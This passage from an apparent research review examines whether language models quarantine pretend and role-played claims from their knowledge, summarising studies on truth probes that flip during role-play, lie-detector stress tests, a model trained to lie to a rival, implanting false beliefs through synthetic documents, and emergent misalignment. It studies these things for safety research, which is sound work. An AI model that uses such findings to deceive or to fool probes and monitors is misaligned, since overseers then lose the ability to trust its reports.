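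The models also don't seem to keep a lasting description of each situation. Information about which color belonged to which object faded from the later activations within about 16 sentences of filler, and the models apparently retrieved it from the original words when a question required it. A child needs some memory of what she has pretended because she cannot reread the start of a game, but a transformer has the whole text available and may not need much of what a Possible World Box does.

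### When the context contradicts a stored fact

Unlike the tea-party text, many pretend premises conflict with what a model learned in training, as when a model plays Aristotle. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this conflict, in which a passage in the context states something false and the model has to answer a question about it.

Models usually follow the passage. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models did so 96% of the time when the passage was fluent. *Three Regimes* also tested five models with a single source and no reminder of what they had learned in training. Four of them followed the source at least 94% of the time in both the low-certainty and high-certainty tests.

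Even an irrelevant passage can affect a model's answers. A model may correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight* when asked directly, yet fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry. *Three Regimes* cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which this happened in over 60% of such cases across six models. The UpDater is supposed to remove only beliefs that conflict with a premise. If these figures hold up, context filters a model's stored knowledge much less precisely than that.

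The competition is partly between attention and the feed-forward block in each layer, which holds much of the model's stored knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found this division in models that process images as well as text. When a picture contradicted common sense, a small set of attention heads (the units that carry out attention) in the upper layers favored the picture, while the feed-forward blocks favored the stored knowledge.

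In 2023, Yu and colleagues reported that some attention heads favor the context and others favor memory. If each head always kept the same role, researchers could look for something like two boxes. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work by Li and colleagues, who found that the same head can switch from one role to the other when the conflict becomes slightly stronger or weaker, and that the effects of changing several heads do not simply add up. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that how well a head works also depends on the subject matter, especially in larger models. On this evidence, a fixed pair of stores looks unlikely, though two stable causal roles could still exist if different heads filled them at different times.

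These experiments present the false statement as plain information, so a model that accepts it is more like someone who has been misinformed than someone who is pretending. They show how far a false premise spreads when nothing marks it as pretend. To measure quarantine, researchers need to give a model the same premise with and without a label such as "in Ann's game", then ask it about the real world.

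## January 2026: what a frame does inside one conversation

In January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to testing the effect of such a label. They measured how a model represents true and false answers as a conversation goes on, and compared conversations in which the model plays a role with ones in which it only tells a story. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters.

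### From one word to a score

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions with undisputed answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. It then rewrote each question so that the opposite answer was correct, which kept a probe from succeeding by favoring "yes" or "no". The researchers gave Gemma every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at each layer as it processed the answer. This let them see how Gemma represents an answer it would never give.

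Their truth probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training on 90% of the questions adjusts the weights so that factual answers tend to score high and non-factual ones low. The remaining questions test whether the probe works on new cases. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

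The researchers summarize the scores for a set of questions as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*, and *a*⁻ is the wrong one. If the probe gives the correct answer about sound a score of 3 and the wrong answer −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe now ranks the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. Raising or lowering both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged. The sign of a margin is easier to interpret than its size, because the scores have no natural unit.

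### Opposite day

The first test used a script of three short exchanges in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The script has the model claim that the Fortune 500 companies are all in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After reading it, Gemma gave mostly wrong answers to general factual questions, as the user had asked. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

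The probe's output changed too. It separated right from wrong answers cleanly at the start and less well after the announcement. After the two examples, it classified right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. A similar probe for ethical questions also reversed, and the result held in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

Two silly examples probably didn't teach the model that the Earth is larger than the sun. Lampinen and colleagues suspected instead that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model is *supposed* to give. Developers train chat models to answer factually, so in ordinary conversations that answer is also the true one.

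*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead when its training examples don't separate the truth from the answer the model is told to give. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to the rival every time. On the rival trials, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may only have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Still, a reversed score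 doesn't prove that a model has lost the truth.

Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. For the rest of their experiments, they trained the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day script, so that the right answer would score higher along the probe's direction even when the model was supposed to give the wrong one.

### Consciousness and chakras

They then tested the retrained probe on two longer conversations. One, published in 2024, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had taken part in neither, but the researchers replayed the text as though it had written the model's lines. They measured the margin as each conversation progressed, using both general questions and questions on the conversation's topic.

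The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations. For on-topic questions it turned negative, so the probe now ranked "yes" as the more factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way, as its accuracy shows:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
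|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

The researchers count denying consciousness as the correct answer, which some philosophers would dispute. They added the chakras conversation because its answers are less ambiguous. That conversation produced the larger drop in accuracy. It also affected answers to questions about what kind of system the model is, perhaps because the model had just called itself a god.

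The inversion appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality, starting roughly a third of the way through the model, so it is not just an adjustment to the output in the final layers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed somewhat less and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly at all. This could be because smaller models are worse at using a long context.

The margins changed in a similar way whether Gemma was given the consciousness conversation or produced its own replies. When Gemma produced its own replies, the researchers kept the user's side as close to the original as they could. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for.

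The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its responses, and the model criticizes its earlier responses. The on-topic margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

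A further experiment tested steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. The researchers trained a separate probe on the word just before the answer to find a direction that predicts "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say no to the chakra questions, but still more likely to say yes to the consciousness questions. A steering method tested only in short conversations could therefore have the opposite effect in a longer one.

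### A civilization inside the sun

In the story experiment, the user asks for a story, the model replies with one, and the user then asks factual questions. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write two science-fiction stories and edited them into this format. One is about a society that lives inside the sun without anyone on Earth knowing. The other is about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model they were testing.

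The margin for on-topic questions hardly changed after the story about the sun. It changed somewhat more after the story about the conscious model, but much less than in the role-play conversations. The researchers graph these changes without giving figures, and their table of Gemma's accuracy doesn't include the stories. They suggest that a model adapts more when the conversation implies that it has been playing a role than when the pretense is explicit.

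That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed more than the label. In the role-plays, the model has already made first-person claims about itself, and the test question continues the exchange. A story has a narrator, and the test question comes after the story ends. A child asked in the middle of a pretend tea party whether the cup is full may well say yes, but after the game she will say it was empty. Either the explicit label or the end of the fiction could account for the small effect. To separate these explanations, researchers could introduce the chakras conversation as a scene in a play and ask the same questions before and after the scene ends. The second story's larger effect may mean it matters whether the fiction gives the model a part to play.

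A model may also treat some fiction as fiction without any label, because its training data included it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 models by filling the context with up to 100 statements that are not true of the real world and then asking whether true statements were correct. Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The invented statements generally changed the models' answers more, and models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Familiar fiction may have less effect because the weights already mark it as fiction. But a hundred nonsense names might also just make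 a model more likely to answer "neither true nor false", which was one of the options.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements under a "facts" heading in the prompt of Qwen3-8B. They then used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through a model into the words they point toward, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared well above the level found with no statement in the prompt. When the model did go along with a false statement, it nearly always said that the statement came from the prompt. So a model can repeat a claim from its context without representing it as true, and the high rates at which models follow a false passage are weak evidence about whether they quarantine its claims from their beliefs.

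One limitation is that the researchers took most of these readings while the model processed text written by a retrained version that does act on the false statements. However, they found similar results when the model only read the prompt.

### What the probe might be tracking

The retrained probe could still be tracking which answer fits the conversation. In the opposite-day script, an explicit instruction makes the expected answer differ from the true one. The consciousness conversation has no such instruction, but "yes" fits what the model has already said about itself. Even if the probe learned to ignore the instruction, its output could still depend on whether an answer is consistent with earlier lines.

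Lampinen and colleagues largely accept this. They mainly conclude that a direction that matches factuality in one setting may mean something else in another, so a monitor that relies on such a probe could misread a long conversation. They interpret the changes as the model playing a role, and do not think they show a change in its underlying knowledge or beliefs. Their best evidence is the argument between two copies, because nobody would expect a belief to reverse every time the other side speaks. They acknowledge that they read the activations after the answer, so they cannot easily test whether the model uses what the probe detects. They also acknowledge that asking the question may itself change the role.

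Earlier work had raised the same worry. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues gave models pairs of related sentences, such as one saying that a picture shows four children playing in water and another saying that the children are wet. The probes' scores for the second sentence generally depended on the first, as they should, but irrelevant sentences often changed them too. The paper also describes critics' concern that a truth probe may detect how widely people hold a belief, or what someone mentioned in the text would think. However, shifting the model's representation of the first sentence along the probe's direction also shifted its representation of the second, which suggests that the direction plays some part in the model's inferences, whatever it stands for. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also acknowledges that its probes may not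 measure truth.

The direction that separates true from false also turns when a model reads more text. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared this direction with and without a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a movie synopsis, in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but they never matched exactly. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. A probe fixed to the old direction would therefore give a smaller margin. But a turn of less than 90 degrees could not reverse the margin, so this drift alone probably doesn't explain the inversions.

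### Can a probe see through the role?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for a probe that follows what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even while it plays someone who disagrees. They gave three models, including Gemma 3 27B, 15 roles whose beliefs conflict with reality. Five of the roles are fictional, among them a wizard from Harry Potter and a Party member from *1984*. The researchers kept only questions that each model answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly in the role.

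Most earlier probes seemed to work when each answer followed the instruction that had produced it, but a probe can pass that test just by detecting the instruction to play a role. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role instruction in Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's score dropped from 0.901 to 0.328 on Jayabahu's scale and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

They then tested what the earlier probes might be detecting instead of truth. In one test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, so they were responding more to whether an answer followed the instructions than to whether it was true. In other tests, some probes picked up how likely an answer was, or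 what the character privately believed, instead of truth.

The researchers trained a new probe on simple factual questions, some with an instruction to give the wrong answer. With both answers under the same role, it scored 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B, and it never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models. It did worst on fictional roles. This is good evidence that a model playing a role still carries information about what it would otherwise call true. Similarly, Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt to play a historical figure changes a truth probe's readings only slightly.

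These results seem to conflict with those from the chakras conversation, since both teams trained their probes on questions the model was supposed to answer wrongly. But von Klinski and colleagues tested single questions after a short instruction, and they say longer conversations still need study. They also read the activations at the end of the answer rather than at the word "yes" or "no". Perhaps Gemma's ordinary answers about chakras could still be read along another direction, or perhaps a long conversation changes more than an instruction does.

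*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a probe for detecting deception also flagged many harmless examples of fiction writing, though the paper does not report how often this happened. A model's activations may therefore have something in common when it writes a story and when it deceives.

### Four designs, one conversation

The story results fit the single-attitude theory, since on-topic claims read much as they had before the story. The role-play results fit it less well, because the theory predicts that a plain claim such as *this model has experiences* should read as false throughout. A defender could reply that, midway through the conversation, "Do you experience qualia?" is a question about the role, so "yes" is true of the character. The questions the researchers quote have no phrase such as "in reality" to rule this out.

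Leslie's theory can explain why the margin in the argument changes with the speaker, since his formula includes who is pretending as well as what they are pretending. But nobody has found a mark for pretense in these conversations, and the researchers didn't test whether the model tracks both speakers' claims at once.

The workspace theory explains why Gemma's answers about chakras flipped while its answers about general science held, since the UpDater is supposed to make this kind of selective change. The theory also requires the original beliefs to survive outside the workspace. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained suggests that they do during short role-plays, but the chakras experiment did not test whether they did.

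On-line simulation would also produce the inverted margins. The model's retention of general facts doesn't count against this account, because someone who comes to believe in chakras still knows that sound cannot cross a vacuum. But the account doesn't explain why the margin reverses with each speaker in the argument. The best evidence for it is that the chakras margin was still negative after the model had criticized its own claims, which in a child would look like contagion.

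## 2025 and 2026: from prompted roles to trained ones

Training changes a model's weights, unlike the chakras conversation, so what a model learns from its training texts can affect every later conversation. A model in training is much like Leslie's infant, who watches her mother talk into a banana and must keep the scene from changing what she knows about telephones. Its training texts include novels, jokes and lies, so it needs some way to keep other people's pretenses out of its knowledge. Researchers have tested this by training models on false claims and then checking how firmly the models hold them.

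### False claims presented as fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were obviously false (for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law), some sounded plausible (for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air), and some concerned recent events.

They compared three methods. In the first, they put the claim in a system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of a conversation. A language model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and they used the most effective one. In the second, they edited the weights directly. In the third, they trained Llama on 40,000 ordinary web documents and 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that a language model had written as if from a world where the claim is true.

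Prompting Llama and training it on documents both led it to use the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Direct editing mostly failed to do this. The researchers then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The model trained on documents usually kept its claim, while the prompted model often dropped it. The same happened when a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate.

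Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but recognized the law as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

A standard truth probe generally rated the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, whether the implanted claim came from a prompt or from training. The only clear exceptions were blatant falsehoods. So a probe can classify a claim as true even though the model will abandon it after a little argument.

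Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from true statements. The probes caught most of the false claims. Among those taught through synthetic documents, though, they missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. One of the probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. But the synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have been responding to traces of that wording.

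### Labels in the training data

Nothing in those documents marked the claims as false, so learning them was not a failure of quarantine, any more than it would be for a child to believe a textbook. Training texts that label their claims as false are a closer comparison to pretend play, where a mother might talk into a banana and signal the pretense with a smile and exaggerated gestures.

There is little direct evidence about such labels. Slocum and colleagues trained models on versions of the data that presented the claim as something to pretend was true, and only a version in chat format fully stopped the model from learning it. They also found that the apparent credibility of a document's source made little difference. Perhaps the chat version worked because models have seen many conversations in which someone asks for a pretense and gets one that stays within the conversation. A label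 on a document may have less effect because the rest of the text treats the claim as true. If so, the position and form of a label matter as well as its meaning, but one set of comparisons is not enough to establish this.

Labeling training examples can work better for habits than for facts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues reported that a model shows less of an unwanted trait if its training examples come with an instruction that calls for that trait. The instruction explains the behavior, so training does less to make the model behave that way in general.

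Sutradhar and Roger used a label for the opposite purpose, to make a model accept whatever the label contains. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, using up to 10,000 claims, and put a marked block stating the claim before each document. Then they put a new false claim in the block. On simple questions, the model acted on such claims without citing the prompt 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after 10,000. It had learned a general rule of treating the block's contents as true. The training included some true claims so that the block would not become a sign of falsehood. However, the model was easier to argue out of a claim than a model trained on that claim alone.

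This design did less damage to the model's general knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things like Hogwarts or a made-up river were real or fictional, and scored how well they separated the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Training on documents about one false claim reduced the score from 0.938 to 0.620, while the model trained with the block kept most of its original ability. The drop after ordinary training is the nearest result in language models to the damage Leslie called representational abuse, since learning one falsehood blurred the difference between real and invented things in general.

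A label that the model can read while it works does not guarantee quarantine either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) measured how often an unreliable source influenced a summary despite instructions to ignore it. When the two sources were the *Encyclopedia Britannica* and fan fiction, the fan fiction influenced 6.7% of the summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.7% of those by OpenAI's o3. Another language model graded the summaries, and both tested models are now more than a year old.

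### Fifteen characters from the past

A character's opinions are marked as the character's own. Sturgeon and colleagues tested what happens to such opinions with 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the persona would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. Because both sets are false, any difference between their probe scores must come from something other than truth.

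The researchers induced the roles in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the context gave facts about the character's life without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, used 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training started from a short description of the character's worldview. It trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own, then to describe itself as the character.

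They compared these roles with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in other areas too. The harmful answers in this comparison were bad medical advice, with no historical character involved.

To test behavior, the researchers had the model state a false claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

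| Method | Accepted minus rejected falsehoods, raw probe score | Probe lift (0 = false, 1 = true) | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in context | +0.46 | not stated | under 14% | not stated |
| System prompt | +0.86 | not stated | under 14% | not stated |
| Fine-tuning in character | +0.93 | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.56 | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
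| Emergent misalignment | does not apply | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues chart the behavioral results for the two methods that change only the context, but do not give the numbers. The share of claims the model defends rises with the depth of the method, so the rates for both context-only methods must be below the fine-tuned model's. The lifts are not strictly comparable, because the one for Open Character Training is the difference between accepted and rejected falsehoods, and the one for emergent misalignment concerns claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible.

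The results for Qwen were similar. Fine-tuning in character produced a lift of +0.04, and the resulting model stood by 17.3% of its claims. The figures were +0.09 and 41.6% for Open Character Training, and +0.15 and 43% for emergent misalignment.

### Why the prompted roles count as shallow

Under the system prompt, the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods was positive for all 15 personas, so the role clearly affected the probe's scores. But the probe did not score accepted falsehoods as true. When the model took on a role, scores fell for every kind of statement, and least for accepted falsehoods. In one comparison, the system prompt lowered the score of simple truths by 2.38, rejected falsehoods by 1.88 and accepted falsehoods by 0.91. Some of the general fall may come from the chat format, which shifts the probe's scores whatever the content.

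After fine-tuning, falsehoods that the persona would have accepted scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true, while truths it would have accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by 0.05, which suggests that they started at about 0.38. The model apparently represents old scientific theories as partly plausible even before it takes on a persona.

The fine-tuned model's behavior matched the probe's results. It defended 64.9% of the truths its character would have accepted, but only 14.2% of the falsehoods. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. When playing Darwin, for example, it could withdraw the claim that the aether exists and still talk like him.

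Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the probe's preference for accepted falsehoods was specific to each character. On Llama, 32 facts about the right character produced a gap of +0.88 in one analysis, while facts about the other characters produced +0.67 and neutral facts from Wikipedia about +0.35. So most of the effect on Llama seems to come from having biographical facts in the context, and little from which person they describe. On Qwen, only the right character's facts produced a positive gap.

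Another probe could tell accepted from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, using a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. The model therefore has information about what a character would have accepted, separate from information about what is true. A tag for the source of a claim would require this separation. But the probe may have detected only whether a claim had ever been widely believed, which would distinguish the falsehoods equally well.

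### When training goes deeper

Fine-tuning in character changed the weights but changed the probe's scores very little. The examples came under a system prompt that described the character, so this was a form of labeled training. It was a weak test of the label, however, because few of the answers can have stated the false claims that the researchers later tested. The 300 prompts included questions such as who the character was and which smell brought back memories. By contrast, the documents that Slocum and colleagues used stated one claim over and over.

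Open Character Training went further, with the Llama model denying modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. It stayed selective, defending 62% of the falsehoods its character would have accepted and 13.5% of those the character would have rejected. The measured shift in its internal representation of truth depends on the probe. The gap at a late layer was +0.20 with a probe retrained on the changed model, but only +0.04 with the original model's probe.

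Emergent misalignment spread furthest beyond its training data. After training on bad medical advice, Llama represented denials of historical atrocities as closer to true (+0.29), while its representation of ordinary factual errors hardly changed (+0.01). The amount of training alone does not explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace on about 7,000 examples, the same number as the misaligned model. The Lovelace model stood by 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model. But misaligned models also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates, so the test partly measures a general tendency to stand by earlier answers.

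The bad medical advice had no label attributing it to someone else, and the model gave it in its own voice. That may be why training on it did more damage than training on Ada Lovelace's opinions, but the two training sets differ in too many other ways to tell.

The study also included five living people and ten fictional characters, among them Gandalf, Sherlock Holmes and C-3PO. For the fictional characters, accepted claims were those true in the fiction, such as that the Force binds the galaxy together. The researchers report the fictional characters only together with the others, in checks that fine-tuning hardly changes the truth probe, so they have not yet shown whether a model keeps invented worlds further from its knowledge than outdated science.

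Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain statements but applied them to chat conversations. In Llama, the probe still did well at ranking true statements above false ones in chat format at layer 56, but it did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30. Several of their results come from layer 30, including the +0.12 for Open Character Training and the score changes under the system prompt, so the results from layer 56 deserve more weight.

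### What a role is

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model already contains characters such as Darwin, and that a prompt or light fine-tuning only retrieves one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who talks to an AI assistant is then talking to something like a character in a story the model is generating. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version, mentions that the company's assistant Claude once promised to deliver snacks to staff in person and said it would be wearing a blazer and tie.

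Murray Shanahan, a co-author of the January 2026 study, had argued with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that people should understand what a chatbot does as role-play, partly to discourage them from attributing mental states to it as they would to a person. Marks and colleagues also see the Assistant as a character, but they recommend reasoning about an AI's psychology in human terms because the character has been modeled on people.

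If even the Assistant is a role, it is unclear what quarantine protects when the model plays Darwin. A child who stops pretending returns to her own beliefs, but a model that stops playing Darwin returns to playing the Assistant. Yet the probes still separate modern truth from Darwin's errors while the model speaks as him. Either the Assistant's view persists beneath the new role, or the knowledge belongs to the underlying model rather than to any character. Neither study can distinguish between these two explanations, and the persona-selection account allows for both. An important open question in *The persona selection model* is whether there are sources of agency outside the Assistant.

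Emergent misalignment is harder for a theory of selection to explain. Choosing a ready-made character should leave the model's truth direction roughly where it was, but the misaligned Llama's truth direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the original (1 would mean no change), compared with about 0.97 after fine-tuning in character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the training that produced the misalignment partly reshaped the model's worldview. Marks and colleagues could reply that training also refines the chosen character, but their account predicts less as it allows for more refinement.

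A role can also affect the model that is playing it. In a forum comment on the persona selection model, Dumas recalls anecdotes about model-written stories in which a character brings out a magic book and announces that its contents will steer the plot. What the character writes in the book does steer the plot, because the model reads those words as it continues the story. Unlike a child's pretend remarks, which fade, everything a model says in a role stays in the text it uses to generate its next words.

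### Why one probe flipped and the other did not

This may help explain why a role barely changed the probe's readings in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse them.

The topics differ, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that how much a model's beliefs vary with context depends mostly on what the beliefs are about. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that blatant falsehoods were the hardest to implant. Gemma was already less reliable about chakras than about general science before the conversation began. But Llama had also treated the aether and similar theories as half plausible from the start, and they didn't flip.

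The length of the conversation explains less. The conversations about chakras and consciousness ran for many turns, while a system prompt is a single instruction. But the margin in the staged argument about consciousness reversed each time the speaker changed, and Slocum and colleagues inverted a probe with a system prompt alone. Sturgeon and colleagues gave 32 exchanges about a character's life to Llama, and the falsehoods it accepted were still not represented as true.

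Lampinen and colleagues' probes read the activations at "yes" or "no" in the model's turn, as it answered a question, while Sturgeon and colleagues' probes read the last word of a statement in the user's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues' results hardly changed when they put the statements in the model's turn, so the two studies' results probably don't differ just because a model playing Darwin need not accept what a user says. A bare statement may still differ from an answer to "Do you experience qualia?", which prompts the model to answer as its character.

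Another difference, which may matter more, is that where a probe flipped, the context already contained arguments for the claims being tested or for closely related ones. These arguments came from the model's own earlier lines in the chakras conversation and from a persuasive prompt in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. The prompt for Darwin described his style and knowledge without mentioning the aether. The story about the sun did state its claims, but as fiction, and the margin hardly moved. Researchers could test this explanation by having a model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns before they read the probe.
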